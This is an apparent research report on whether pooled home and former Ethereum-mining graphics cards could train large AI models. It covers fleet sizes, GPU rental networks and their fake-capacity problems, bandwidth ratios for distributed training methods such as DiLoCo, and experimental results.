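Memory speed limited how fast a graphics card could mine Ethereum. An Nvidia RTX 3080, a popular gaming card, made about 95 million guesses a second, which required reading 778 GB from memory. Its memory is rated at 760 GB a second, but miners often ran it slightly faster. An ASIC needed the same kind of memory, so it had little advantage. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that Ethereum ASICs were not much more efficient than graphics cards until shortly before Ethereum mining ended. ChainCatcher (2022) cites an estimate by Bitpro, a dealer in used cards, that 90% of miners used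 graphics cards and 10% used ASICs.

### How many cards there were

Ethereum's network made 874 trillion guesses a second on 7 September 2022, 18.6% below its record, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023). That puts the record, set in May 2022, at about 1,070 trillion. Dividing the record by the speed of a typical card gives an estimate of the number of cards, but the estimate depends heavily on which card was typical.

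| Assumption | Guesses per card per second (million) | Cards at the peak (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Every card was among the fastest | 100 | 11 |
| Cards drew a typical amount of power | 47 (implied) | 23 |
| Every card was an AMD RX 590, a 2018 model | 27 | 39 |

The first row uses a speed from McDonald's *Ethereum Emissions* (2021), and the last uses one from *Green NFTs* (2022). The middle row starts from McDonald's estimate that the network drew 3.3 GW at its peak. The median card in user benchmarks drew 109 watts, or about 145 after adding McDonald's allowances for the power supply, the rest of the computer, cooling and grid losses. Dividing the network's power by this figure and removing a tenth for ASICs leaves about 20 million cards. The middle row is probably the best of the three estimates, because miners used a wide mix of old and new cards. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge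 Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) also suggests about 20 million, for a slightly smaller network in September.

Sales figures give a rougher check. TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in the last two years* reports another Bitpro estimate, which covers about 18 months. At an average of $1,056 per card, that spending would have bought about 14 million new cards, which is compatible with a fleet of 20 million that included older ones. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) reports a much lower figure from Jon Peddie Research, which tracks shipments. The firm estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 cards that quarter, a pace of 2.8 million a year. But the network added some 430 trillion guesses a second between May 2021 and May 2022, which would have required 4.3 million of even the fastest cards.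 Purchases must have increased after that quarter, unless much of the growth came from ASICs and older cards.

Twenty million cards is about 70 times the 280,000 active on Folding@home at its 2020 peak. Two of the most common models in mining software statistics from November 2021 were the AMD RX 580 and the Nvidia RTX 3070, with rated speeds of about 6 and 20 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If those two cards mark the range, the fleet had a rated speed of 120 to 400 exaflops. Colossus 2's chips would reach about 100 exaflops in the same arithmetic. They reach 3,000 at 8 bits, but cards like the RX 580 run no faster at that precision. This is the only precedent in which a pool of general-purpose hardware came anywhere near the size that a frontier run needs.

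Ethereum's mining machines were also more scattered than Bitcoin's. McDonald looked at about 70,000 machines a day in one mining pool and found that single-card machines supplied 3% of the hash rate and larger ones, typically with about six cards, supplied 74%. A six-card machine draws about 750 watts and fits in a garage. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) reports that small-scale and individual miners still made up most of the network.

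### Where the cards went

On 15 September Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which people earn the right to add blocks by locking up coins as a deposit, so it no longer used graphics cards. The main alternatives for their owners were smaller coins with similar puzzles, but these paid just over $1 million a day in total, while Ethereum had paid about $20 million.

Many miners tried them anyway. Kiffer and colleagues converted the other coins' hash rates into Ethereum equivalents and found that at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate moved to those coins at first. The newcomers had to share the same small rewards, so most soon left. An RTX 3090 that had grossed $2.80 a day now brought in about $0.65 in a test by Tom's Hardware, while its computer used $0.96 of electricity. Five months later, at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate, or roughly two million cards, was still mining the other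 coins for about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. Some owners were betting on higher prices, and others used the heat.

Harper and Vera (2022) had predicted this fairly well in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*. They calculated that the other coins could support 16% of the machines before a miner paying $0.06 per kilowatt-hour stopped making money. The closeness of this simple break-even estimate suggests that most of these owners responded to money and had little attachment to mining itself.

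Nobody counted how many cards went to gamers. Sales had begun well before the switch, and prices of three popular Nvidia cards fell by about 60% between August 2021 and August 2022, according to *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022). Harper expected small miners who did not move to another coin to sell or scrap their cards. Resale may have been the most common outcome, and it put the cards back in home computers, where an organiser would have to recruit their owners one at a time.

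### Why few moved into AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about eleven weeks after Ethereum mining ended, and AI companies were soon short of chips. But Bitpro estimated that only 5% to 15% of mining cards were suitable for AI and similar work, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). The head of Together, a cloud company, estimated that about 20% could train AI models, as PYMNTS's *AI Boom Means 'Mining 2.0' for Crypto Survivors* reports. In a fleet of 20 million cards, that would be one to four million usable cards.

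One reason was that mining needed just over 5 GB of memory, so miners had no need to pay for more than an 8 GB card. Another was the links inside the machines. A mining card builds the data set in its own memory and sends out only an occasional answer, so a slow connection to the rest of the computer is enough. TechPowerUp describes an ASUS circuit board made for miners that takes 19 cards, 18 of them on single-lane links that each carry about 1 GB a second, a sixteenth of what a full slot carries. Cards that train a model together have to pass large amounts of data through those links.

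Mining sites were often unsuitable for AI too, because miners had looked for cheap power, frequently in remote places with modest internet connections. Hashrate Index, a mining data site, notes that companies running finished models for users increasingly want machines within about 100 miles of a big city, and that training needs very fast links between the cards. Miners also had to learn to find and keep customers, which they had not needed to do when a mining pool paid them for any valid work they sent.

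HIVE, a Canadian company with 38,000 Nvidia cards, made one of the most determined attempts. It first had to buy new servers with better processors and more storage, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. T-Net (2023) reported that by December 2023 HIVE had listed only 2,600 cards for rent, 7% of its fleet, and was buying 96 new H100s for AI. Its computing revenue for the fourth quarter was $900,000. If the listed cards earned all of it, each made about $3.80 a day, more than an RTX 3090 had made mining Ethereum.

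HIVE also owned some A40s, data-centre cards with 48 GB of memory. Miller (2026) reports in *HIVE's Innovation in AI Training Across Borders* that researchers at Columbia University used A40s in Paraguay for two months to train language models. Other mining companies mostly entered AI by buying new chips. Bit Digital, for example, spent $35 million on a system with 1,056 of them, according to Blockworks' *From BTC to HPC* (2024).

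### Tokens for volunteer science

Unlike Ethereum, where large payments stopped, three smaller tokens introduced modest payments to pools that already existed. Gridcoin, launched in 2013, gives coins to BOINC volunteers in proportion to their recent credit. Curecoin and FoldingCoin, both launched in 2014, did the same for Folding@home points. Volunteers for all three share a limited issue of coins, as Bitcoin's miners do.

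| Network | Before the tokens | After |
|---|---|---|
| BOINC, active hosts | 527,880 (2010) | 130,853 (2026) |
| BOINC, average speed | 5.4 petaFLOP/s (2010) | 15.2 petaFLOP/s (2026) |
| Folding@home, native speed | 9 petaFLOP/s (2013) | 12.9 petaFLOP/s (2025) |

The dates are too far apart to isolate the effect of the tokens, and participation might have fallen further without them. But the tokens clearly didn't reverse the decline. Folding@home had only about 30,000 volunteers in February 2020, after almost six years when volunteers could earn tokens. Its speed rose well above the 2013 level in between, and some token earners may have bought better cards, but cards were getting faster anyway.

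Growth in a token's own team is weak evidence that the token attracted new volunteers. Curecoin paid only members of its Folding@home team, and Gridcoin had a similar rule in its early years, so an existing volunteer could start earning by changing teams. The tokens seem to have mainly rewarded people who were already volunteering. Anyone who only wanted money could have earned more from the same graphics card by mining Ethereum. Folding@home's appeal to fight COVID-19, which offered no payment, brought in more than 400,000 devices in two weeks.

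### Cards advertised and cards available

A newer group of networks rents out graphics cards for AI. Akash runs an auction in which owners bid to supply what a customer asks for. io.net groups cards from many owners so that a customer can rent them together. Salad rents out gamers' idle computers. Most of this work is inference, which means running trained models and needs far less communication between machines than training.

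io.net became a warning about capacity claims in April 2024. It was about to hand out its new token to people who had supplied cards, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company's founder, Ahmad Shadid, reported that about 1.8 million fake cards had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some people sold software that made one card look like several, and others used leaked user IDs to display machines that didn't exist.

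The public counts were almost useless for a while. Chainspot lists four for that month, ranging from 7,648 cards to 564,306. Shadid said that tests had verified 120,000, but Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports doubts about that number too. *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), from the Taiwanese site ABMedia, reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. The second figure was an undercount, because genuine owners also lost their connection until they restarted and updated their software. io.net later began to show connected and verified cards separately, though even a verified card may have no customer.

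Ethereum never had this problem because it paid for correct answers to a puzzle, which a nonexistent card could not produce. A rental network that pays owners for being available before customers have arrived has to check from a distance that each card is real and idle, which is much harder.

Real cards can be hard to rent, too. GPU.net, another marketplace, advertised 121,000 cards from 42 suppliers. According to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *GPU.net*, testers from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, got an error whenever they tried to book its H100s or H200s of the type used in large servers. They eventually rented one H100 of a slower type and a machine with two L40S cards. One of the two machines came without the drivers it needed.

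Salad provides the best evidence of a working pool of home cards. It began by mining with gamers' computers and switched to AI when Ethereum mining ended. By September 2026 it listed more than 60,000 cards active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. That is about a fifth of the peak at Folding@home, where volunteers were unpaid, and 0.3% of the Ethereum fleet. The start-ups following it advertise much larger numbers. Far Labs, based in Abu Dhabi, first spoke of more than 100 million idle cards, as HackerNoon reports, and later of 3 billion, according to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*. Both figures count cards that people own, so they don't show how many would join. Far Labs and its rival Evolving Edge are aiming at smaller open models, which fit on home cards, rather than frontier work.

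Tom's Hardware describes the pay these start-ups offer as close to the minimum wage, but warns that profitability is unproven. The description looks generous, because the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, while Salad, according to Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026), charges customers about $0.99 per card-hour. The card's owner can receive only part of that, and their income also depends on how many hours customers rent the card.

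One start-up plans to install its own units at people's houses instead of using idle cards. Each unit would have 16 Nvidia processors, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*. Jonathan Koomey, who studies data-centre energy use, cautions that the benefits of home units would have to outweigh the economies of scale of an ordinary data centre.

### What payment would have to buy

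Ethereum paid far more per card than the science tokens ever did, enough to make people buy hardware. In May 2021 the network made 643 trillion guesses a second, equivalent to about 14 million cards at the average speed estimated above. The year's $18 billion works out to roughly $1,300 for each of those cards. Electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour would have cost about $120 per card, so a new card at Bitpro's average price of $1,056 could pay for itself in less than a year.

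A training pool that paid as well as Ethereum did could probably gather millions of cards. It could also require more memory, just as Ethereum's growing data set forced out the 4 GB cards. But it would need a comparable source of money. Ethereum paid miners mostly in newly created coins, which had value because people wanted to hold or use them, so it didn't need customers for the computing itself. A pool could also issue a token, but cards with enough memory for training cost far more than the ones most miners bought, and AI companies are already competing for the chips. Owners would also have little reason to stay if the token's price fell.

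## Calculating how much communication each kind of work needs

Payments on Ethereum's scale might gather millions of graphics cards, but the cards could train one model together only if their internet connections kept up with them. The useful measure here is the number of FLOP a machine does for each byte it has to exchange. Dividing the machine's speed by this ratio gives the connection it needs:

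link speed (bytes per second) = computing speed (FLOP/s) ÷ FLOP per byte

A machine that does 10^12 FLOP/s on work with a ratio of a million FLOP per byte has to move a million bytes a second, or 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which home broadband can easily handle. If the ratio is a thousand, the same machine needs 8 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

### The ratio for the older networks

*Distributed Computing Economics* (Gray, 2003) used a similar ratio to work out when sending a job to someone else's computer saved money. At the prices of the time, a dollar bought either a gigabyte of internet traffic or about 10 trillion processor instructions. The free computing was therefore worth more than the traffic only if a job needed more than 10,000 instructions per byte. According to *Astropulse* (2012), a paper on a sister project of SETI@home, a project suits BOINC only if it passes this kind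 of test.

SETI@home passed easily, since a work unit in the later years took about 3 × 10^13 FLOP and 700,000 bytes, or about 4 × 10^7 FLOP per byte. Gray's figures for 2003 give nearly the same ratio. His typical computer worked for 12 hours on half a megabyte, which at his prices is about 3 × 10^7 instructions per byte. Moretti reported in *Is anyone talking?* (2001) that a work unit took about two minutes to download over a telephone line, so a computer that then worked for 12 hours needed its modem for about 0.3% of the time. Anderson and Fedak concluded in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* that volunteers' computers could handle much more data-intensive work than the projects of 2006 were giving them.

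The project's server had less spare bandwidth because it had to supply every host. A 100 Mbit/s connection carries 12.5 million bytes a second, which at 4 × 10^7 floating-point operations per byte is enough to supply about 0.5 petaFLOP/s of computing. SETI@home's average speed was 0.1 petaFLOP/s in 2006 and 0.6 in 2020, which helps explain why work units filled the laboratory's line.

Bitcoin's ratio is far higher, although it counts guesses rather than FLOP. An Antminer S21 Pro makes about 1.4 × 10^17 guesses in ten minutes. Even if it exchanged a megabyte with its mining pool in that time, a generous estimate, it would make more than 10^11 guesses per byte.

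These ratios count only the data that goes into a job and the results that come out, which is enough when the machines don't communicate with each other. Gray's example of a job where they do is a simulation of a crack spreading through an object. It needed a tightly connected cluster because the processors had to exchange so much data during the run, even though its ratio of over a million instructions per byte of input and output made it look suited to scattered computers.

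Training a neural network can take hundreds of times as much computation per byte of input as SETI@home. Epoch AI estimates that training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At four bytes per token, the training text is about 4 terabytes, which works out to about 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per byte. Almost all of the difficulty of distributing training comes from the traffic between machines.

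### Ordinary training over a home connection

In data parallelism, where every node holds a copy of the model, computation and traffic are easy to estimate. For each token, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Computing the gradient takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A node that trains a model with N parameters on b tokens per step therefore does about 6Nb FLOP per step.

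The nodes then average their gradients, usually by all-reduce. Each node is assigned one slice of the gradient to average. It sends its other slices to the nodes assigned to them, which takes about 4N bytes at 32 bits per entry. After averaging its own slice, it sends the result to every other node, which takes about another 4N bytes. Each node therefore uploads about 8N bytes per step and downloads the same amount. Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, so upload speed limits how quickly the nodes can finish this exchange.

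The ratio is 6Nb ÷ 8N, or 0.75b. Model size cancels out because the computation and the gradient both grow in proportion to it, so only the number of tokens per step matters. At 4,096 tokens, the ratio is about 3,000. It would be lower for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If each token uses a tenth of them, the computation falls to a tenth, but over thousands of tokens nearly every parameter still gets a gradient entry.

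Suppose a graphics card does 8 × 10^13 useful FLOP/s, about a quarter of what an H100 would do in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Its uplink runs at 60 Mbit/s, the typical home speed that Epoch AI uses, or 7.5 million bytes a second. To stay busy, the card needs to do about 10^7 FLOP for each byte it transfers. Ordinary training does about 3,500 times less computation per byte than that. With a model of a billion parameters, the card would compute for 0.3 seconds and then spend 18 minutes exchanging gradients.

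At a ratio of 3,000, the card would need about 210 Gbit/s. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024), a post for the start-up Pluralis, gives typical speeds of 500 Gbit/s inside a data centre and 200 Mbit/s over the internet. This method of training is therefore practical inside a data centre but hopeless over the internet.

Epoch AI's best-known example of this calculation uses DeepSeek-V3. Exchanging gradients for its 671 billion parameters at 60 Mbit/s would take about eight days per update. Communication alone would take about 5,000 years over the model's 235,000 updates.

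The simplest way to raise the ratio is to give each node more tokens per step. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called DeDLOC that does this. Its nodes add up gradients at their own pace and exchange them only once the whole group has processed a very large batch. The result is mathematically the same as large-batch training in a data centre. But reaching a ratio of 10^7 this way would take 14 million tokens per node, so even DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would be enough for only four nodes, and a larger pool needs a different training method.

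### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each node take many steps alone between exchanges. A round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives the total change it made.
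4. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the shared starting parameters, and begin the next round from the result. This is the outer step.

The averaged change has as many entries as a gradient, so each exchange moves as much data as before, but exchanges happen only once every H inner steps. This raises the ratio to 0.75bH. DiLoCo used up to 500 inner steps, which raises the ratio from about 3,000 to 1.5 million. Even then, the card in the example would train for two and a half minutes and need 18 minutes for the exchange.

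The method only approximates ordinary training. After the first inner step, the nodes' copies of the model differ, so each node computes its next gradient for a slightly different model. The copies keep drifting apart until the outer step, and averaging them doesn't give exactly what one long run would have produced. The loss of quality grows with the number of nodes.

### Sending smaller messages

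Nodes can also compress what they send through quantisation, which stores each entry in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes every message eight times smaller. Combined with 500 inner steps, this brings the ratio to about 1.2 × 10^7, just above the minimum for the 60 Mbit/s uplink. The card would train for 154 seconds and exchange data for 133 seconds. The same two changes would cut the communication time for DeepSeek-V3 from 5,000 years to about 15 months.

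Sparsification means sending only some of the entries in an update, either the largest ones or a random selection. Epoch AI counts sending a quarter of them as a fourfold reduction. The reduction is probably smaller when a node picks the largest entries, because it must also send their positions. At 4 bits per entry, sending a quarter of the entries takes an average of one bit per parameter, and sending their positions takes at least another 0.8 bits, so the message shrinks by a factor of about 2.2 instead of four. Different nodes also pick different entries, so the combined update can be much denser than any one node's message. With random selection, nodes don't need to send positions if they agree on the random numbers in advance, but they may leave out important entries.

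Both kinds of compression introduce errors, which nodes can partly correct with error feedback. Each node stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, and adds it to the next message. If a node can send only whole numbers and one entry of its update is always 0.3, simple rounding would send zero every time. With error feedback, the leftovers build up until they round to one, and over ten rounds the node sends a total of three, the same as the sum of the original values.

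A card that alternates between 154 seconds of training and 133 seconds of communication is idle for almost half the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, reduces this waiting by dividing the parameters into groups and exchanging them at different times while training continues. DeDLOC also reduces it by computing the next gradient while the previous one is still being sent, so each update arrives one round late. Both techniques let a card approach full speed on a connection that is only just fast enough, although the ratio of communication to training stays the same.

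### Splitting the model by layers

So far every node has held the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers, the stages that data passes through in order. For each token, a node receives a list of numbers called activations from the previous node, runs them through its own layers and sends the result to the next node. Each node then sends corrections of the same size back to the node before it.

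The length of that list is the model's width, d. A standard language-model layer has about 12d² parameters, so training it takes about 72d² FLOP per token. At 16 bits per number, a node uploads 2d bytes of activations and 2d bytes of corrections per token. The ratio for one layer is therefore 72d² ÷ 4d, or 18d FLOP per byte uploaded. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, which researchers call the square-cube law. Here the ratio depends on the model and not on the number of tokens per step, the reverse of data parallelism.

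Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is 8,192 numbers wide. The ratio for one of its layers is about 150,000, which is around 50 times higher than for ordinary data parallelism but still 70 times too low for the card in the example. Putting several layers on each node would raise the ratio, but a home card can hold very few.

Pluralis closes most of this gap by restricting the activations to a small subspace. If a list of 8,192 numbers can vary in only about 82 independent ways, a node can send about 82 numbers and the next node can rebuild the whole list from them. Epoch AI reports reductions of up to 100-fold, which would raise the ratio for one layer to about 1.5 × 10^7.

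The table gives the connection the example card would need in each case. The SETI@home row assumes the card is processing that project's work units, each of which it would finish in less than half a second.

| Work | FLOP per byte | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SETI@home work units | 4 × 10^7 | 15 Mbit/s |
| Data parallelism, 4,096 tokens per step | 3 × 10^3 | 210 Gbit/s |
| With 500 inner steps | 1.5 × 10^6 | 420 Mbit/s |
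| With 500 inner steps and 4-bit messages | 1.2 × 10^7 | 52 Mbit/s |
| One layer, 8,192 wide | 1.5 × 10^5 | 4.3 Gbit/s |
| One layer, activations compressed 100-fold | 1.5 × 10^7 | 43 Mbit/s |

On these figures, a home connection is only just fast enough. An H100 at 30% utilisation is nearly four times as fast as the example card, so it would need about 190 Mbit/s with 500 inner steps and 4-bit messages. A pool that splits its model by layers also needs several nodes for each layer, partly so that the layer survives when a node leaves. These nodes have to average their changes as well as pass activations along. Each node's connection carries both kinds of traffic, which together would need about 95 Mbit/s at the settings in the table, though processing more tokens per step would reduce the averaging traffic.

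### Updates in sequence

Updates have to happen one after another, so even with fast connections, a run takes at least the time for one update multiplied by the number of updates.

Splitting a model by layers makes each update slower, because data has to travel through all the nodes in turn. A model with 120 layers on 120 nodes needs about 240 transfers per update, forwards and back. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds over the internet, an update takes at least 12 seconds. Over a run with as many updates as DeepSeek-V3's, that adds up to 33 days. At the 9 microseconds per transfer that Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes for a data centre, the total would be under nine minutes. Data centres eventually face a similar "latency wall", but Epoch AI puts it at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP for a three-month run, 20,000 times the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run.

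The nodes can keep working during those 12 seconds if the organiser cuts each batch into many small pieces, because node one can then start on the second piece as soon as it has passed on the first. This doesn't shorten the time the data takes to travel between nodes.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates a run needs, but only up to a point. A gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and averaging over more data makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, doubling the batch hardly changes it, so the run needs nearly as many updates as before and each one takes twice as much computation. The batch size at which this starts is called the critical batch size. Epoch AI cites a 2024 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that it is 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens, so it grows roughly as the square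 root of the amount of training data.

The critical batch size limits how many copies of the model a pool can use. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a conventional model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have about 2.9 trillion parameters and see 58 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a critical batch of about 52 million tokens, enough for about 13,000 cards at 4,096 tokens each. Finishing that run in 100 days would take about 1.4 million of the example cards. Giving each card fewer tokens would let more cards take part but would lower the ratio of computation to traffic. Low-communication training may not avoid this limit, because adding nodes to DiLoCo also brings diminishing returns. The critical batch estimate is rough because Epoch AI found little solid research on how critical batch sizes grow in large models.

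### Memory

Most of those 1.4 million cards would have to share copies of the model anyway, because one card could not hold a whole copy. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that guide each update. A card with 24 GB can therefore train about 1.5 billion parameters, before counting the memory needed for activations. A copy of the 2.9-trillion-parameter model would need almost 2,000 such cards.

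Long is more optimistic about small devices. A single layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and a node can keep data it isn't using in the computer's main memory. The graphics chip in some home computers can also use all of the main memory. Apple's M3 Max offers up to 128 GB, more than the H100's 80 GB, but the H100 reads its memory about eight times as fast.

For much larger models, Long suggests adding layers instead of widening them, so that each layer still fits on one device. But more layers would add to the delays described above. A model with 2.9 trillion parameters and layers 8,192 wide would need about 3,600 layers. With one layer per node, each update would spend six minutes in transit, and the run's 1.1 million updates would take more than 12 years. Wider layers would avoid these delays, but each would have to be split between several cards that exchange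 results after every one or two matrix multiplications, which developers currently do only over the fastest links in a data centre. Nodes could also keep working with out-of-date parameters while they wait. Long considers this asynchronous approach promising but acknowledges it can make training unstable.

### Slow and unreliable machines

A slow card need not delay the others much. In DeDLOC, a card that is half as fast simply contributes half as many tokens to each batch. A slow connection does more damage, because no node can begin the next update until it has the whole averaged gradient. Diskin and colleagues describe the number of updates per second as the smaller of two rates:

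- the tokens that all nodes together process per second, divided by the batch size
- the rate at which the worst-connected node can receive the full averaged gradient

Adding a fast graphics card on a poor connection helps the pool compute gradients faster but may slow down averaging them, so it can slow the whole pool down. DeDLOC recalculates the best way to divide the work as machines join and leave. It may leave some cards idle, or use a well-connected computer without a graphics card only for averaging.

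Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, at least one had network trouble in most rounds, so an average that required everybody would usually fail. They instead averaged within small groups whose membership changes each round. A thousand nodes in groups of ten can reach an exact average in three rounds, and a failure spoils the result for only one group. But each node then exchanges its gradient three times instead of once, which would cut the ratio to about a third.

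BOINC can reissue an abandoned work unit weeks later, but a gradient is computed for one particular model update. If a gradient is missing, the pool has to either delay the update while another machine recomputes it or update the model without it.

### Checking a gradient

Gradients are harder to check than the results of the older networks. In 2001, SETI@home checked results by sending every work unit to three hosts. Checking a gradient also means repeating the work, but the second machine needs exactly the same parameters as the first had at that step.

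Tolerating those differences is riskier in training than it was in SETI@home. Korpela and colleagues could accept signal strengths that differed by 1% because each result was independent of the others. In training, a dishonest node could push every gradient slightly in the same direction while staying within a similar tolerance, and the effect would build up over thousands of updates. There is also less time to catch a false gradient, because it enters every copy of the model at the next average, whereas a false SETI@home result could stay in a database until the project compared it with another host's answer. Low-communication training makes each check take longer, since the second machine has to repeat hundreds of inner steps.

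Epoch AI expects that neither unreliable machines nor a lack of trust will prevent training at scale, and considers bandwidth the more important obstacle. That seems reasonable for a pool of a few dozen known companies, but a pool that pays anonymous contributors would have to use much of its capacity for checking their work.

### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating the answers to be scored is much more like SETI@home's work. A node needs only a recent copy of the model, and if the node disappears, the pool loses only that node's unfinished answers.

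Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and downloading the model at 16 bits takes 2 bytes per parameter, so the ratio of FLOP to downloaded bytes equals the number of tokens the node generates from each copy. An 8-billion-parameter model is a 16 GB download, which takes about 11 minutes at 200 Mbit/s. A card generating 500 tokens a second would produce about 320,000 tokens in that time, for a ratio of 320,000. That is well below SETI@home's ratio, but it is enough, because generation uses much less of a chip's arithmetic speed than training does. The card has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of the time while it does so.

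At four bytes per token, the card would upload only 2,000 bytes of answers a second, so a home connection's slow upload speed hardly matters. The download can run in the background while the card works with its previous copy of the model, which would then be between 11 and 22 minutes old. If the training method tolerates copies that are five updates out of date, the pool can make an update roughly every four minutes.

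Several features of reinforcement learning increase the share of the work that scattered machines can do. Generating answers takes more hours than computing the gradient on the same chips, because the chips spend time waiting for memory, even though computing the gradient takes about twice as many FLOP as running the model forwards. Some developers discard any group of answers that all scored the same, since comparing them provides no training signal, and the nodes must then generate replacements. A program can often score an answer with little compute, for example by running its code, although a correct answer doesn't prove that the node used the right model.

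The remaining work, turning the scored answers into gradients and updating the model, is still tightly coupled, so the machines doing it need fast links to one another or the low-communication methods above. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that has already had ordinary training, so a pool that only generates answers depends on someone else to supply that model.

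## Trials of neural network training on pooled machines

In theory, a home internet connection has just enough bandwidth for low-communication training. But copies of the model that train separately drift apart, and only experiments can measure how much this harms the final model. Google has run the most careful experiments, on its own hardware. Start-ups have attempted the harder task of training on pools where many of the machines belong to other people.

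### Loss as the copies multiply

The first tests of DiLoCo, in 2023, used eight nodes and models of up to 400 million parameters. The models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones, although the nodes exchanged data 500 times less often. But the models were tiny, and the tests left open how the method's drawbacks change with model size.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this for seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained up to eight copies in parallel, synchronised them every 30 steps, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each case. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table compares the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, with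 that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens. A minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computing. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. The number of tokens grows in proportion to N, so the computing grows as N². By that curve, ordinary training could have matched the eight-copy model of 2.4 billion parameters with a model about 11% smaller, using about 20% less computing.

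The results in the one-copy column have nothing to do with communication, because a single copy has no other copy to exchange data with. DiLoCo's outer step evidently improves training by itself, so a fairer measure of the loss from splitting a run compares several copies with one copy trained by the same method. By that measure, eight copies did 1.5% worse than one at 2.4 billion parameters, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the computing.

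Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results clearly support this up to 2.4 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the gap seems to stop shrinking when DiLoCo trains four copies of the model. Based on the published losses, its loss is 0.26% higher than ordinary training's at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. (Their table gives 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but the two losses beside it, 2.230 and 2.224, differ by 0.27%.) The fitted curves had implied that DiLoCo with four copies would overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. Imperfect settings for the two largest models may partly explain why it did not.

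They also varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step worked worst. Beyond that, longer gaps raised the loss, though less so for larger models. Sites need good connections even when the gaps are long. In their simulation of a 10-billion-parameter model, a site needed 1.4 Gbit/s to spend half its time computing if it exchanged data every 100 steps, and 0.5 Gbit/s if it did so every 300 steps.

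### Google's tests with failing and departing machines

In the original DiLoCo, one stalled node holds up all the others at the next exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by having a central program merge updates from whichever copies of the model have sent them in time, while the other copies keep training and catch up later. The team tested the method on variants of Gemma 4, Google's open model, with up to 9 billion parameters.

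Eight copies of a 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. The researchers then simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. They used hardware about a thousandth of that size and reproduced the failures by dropping the share of each batch that the larger cluster would have lost. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work and still scored 69.8% on the benchmarks. Ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even with software that lets it continue on the surviving chips.

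Home computers are far less dependable than Google's chips. The SETI@home hosts that Kondo and colleagues studied typically ran for about eight hours before an interruption, so a volunteer pool of around 1,100 such machines would have about as many interruptions as the 1.2 million chips in Google's simulation.

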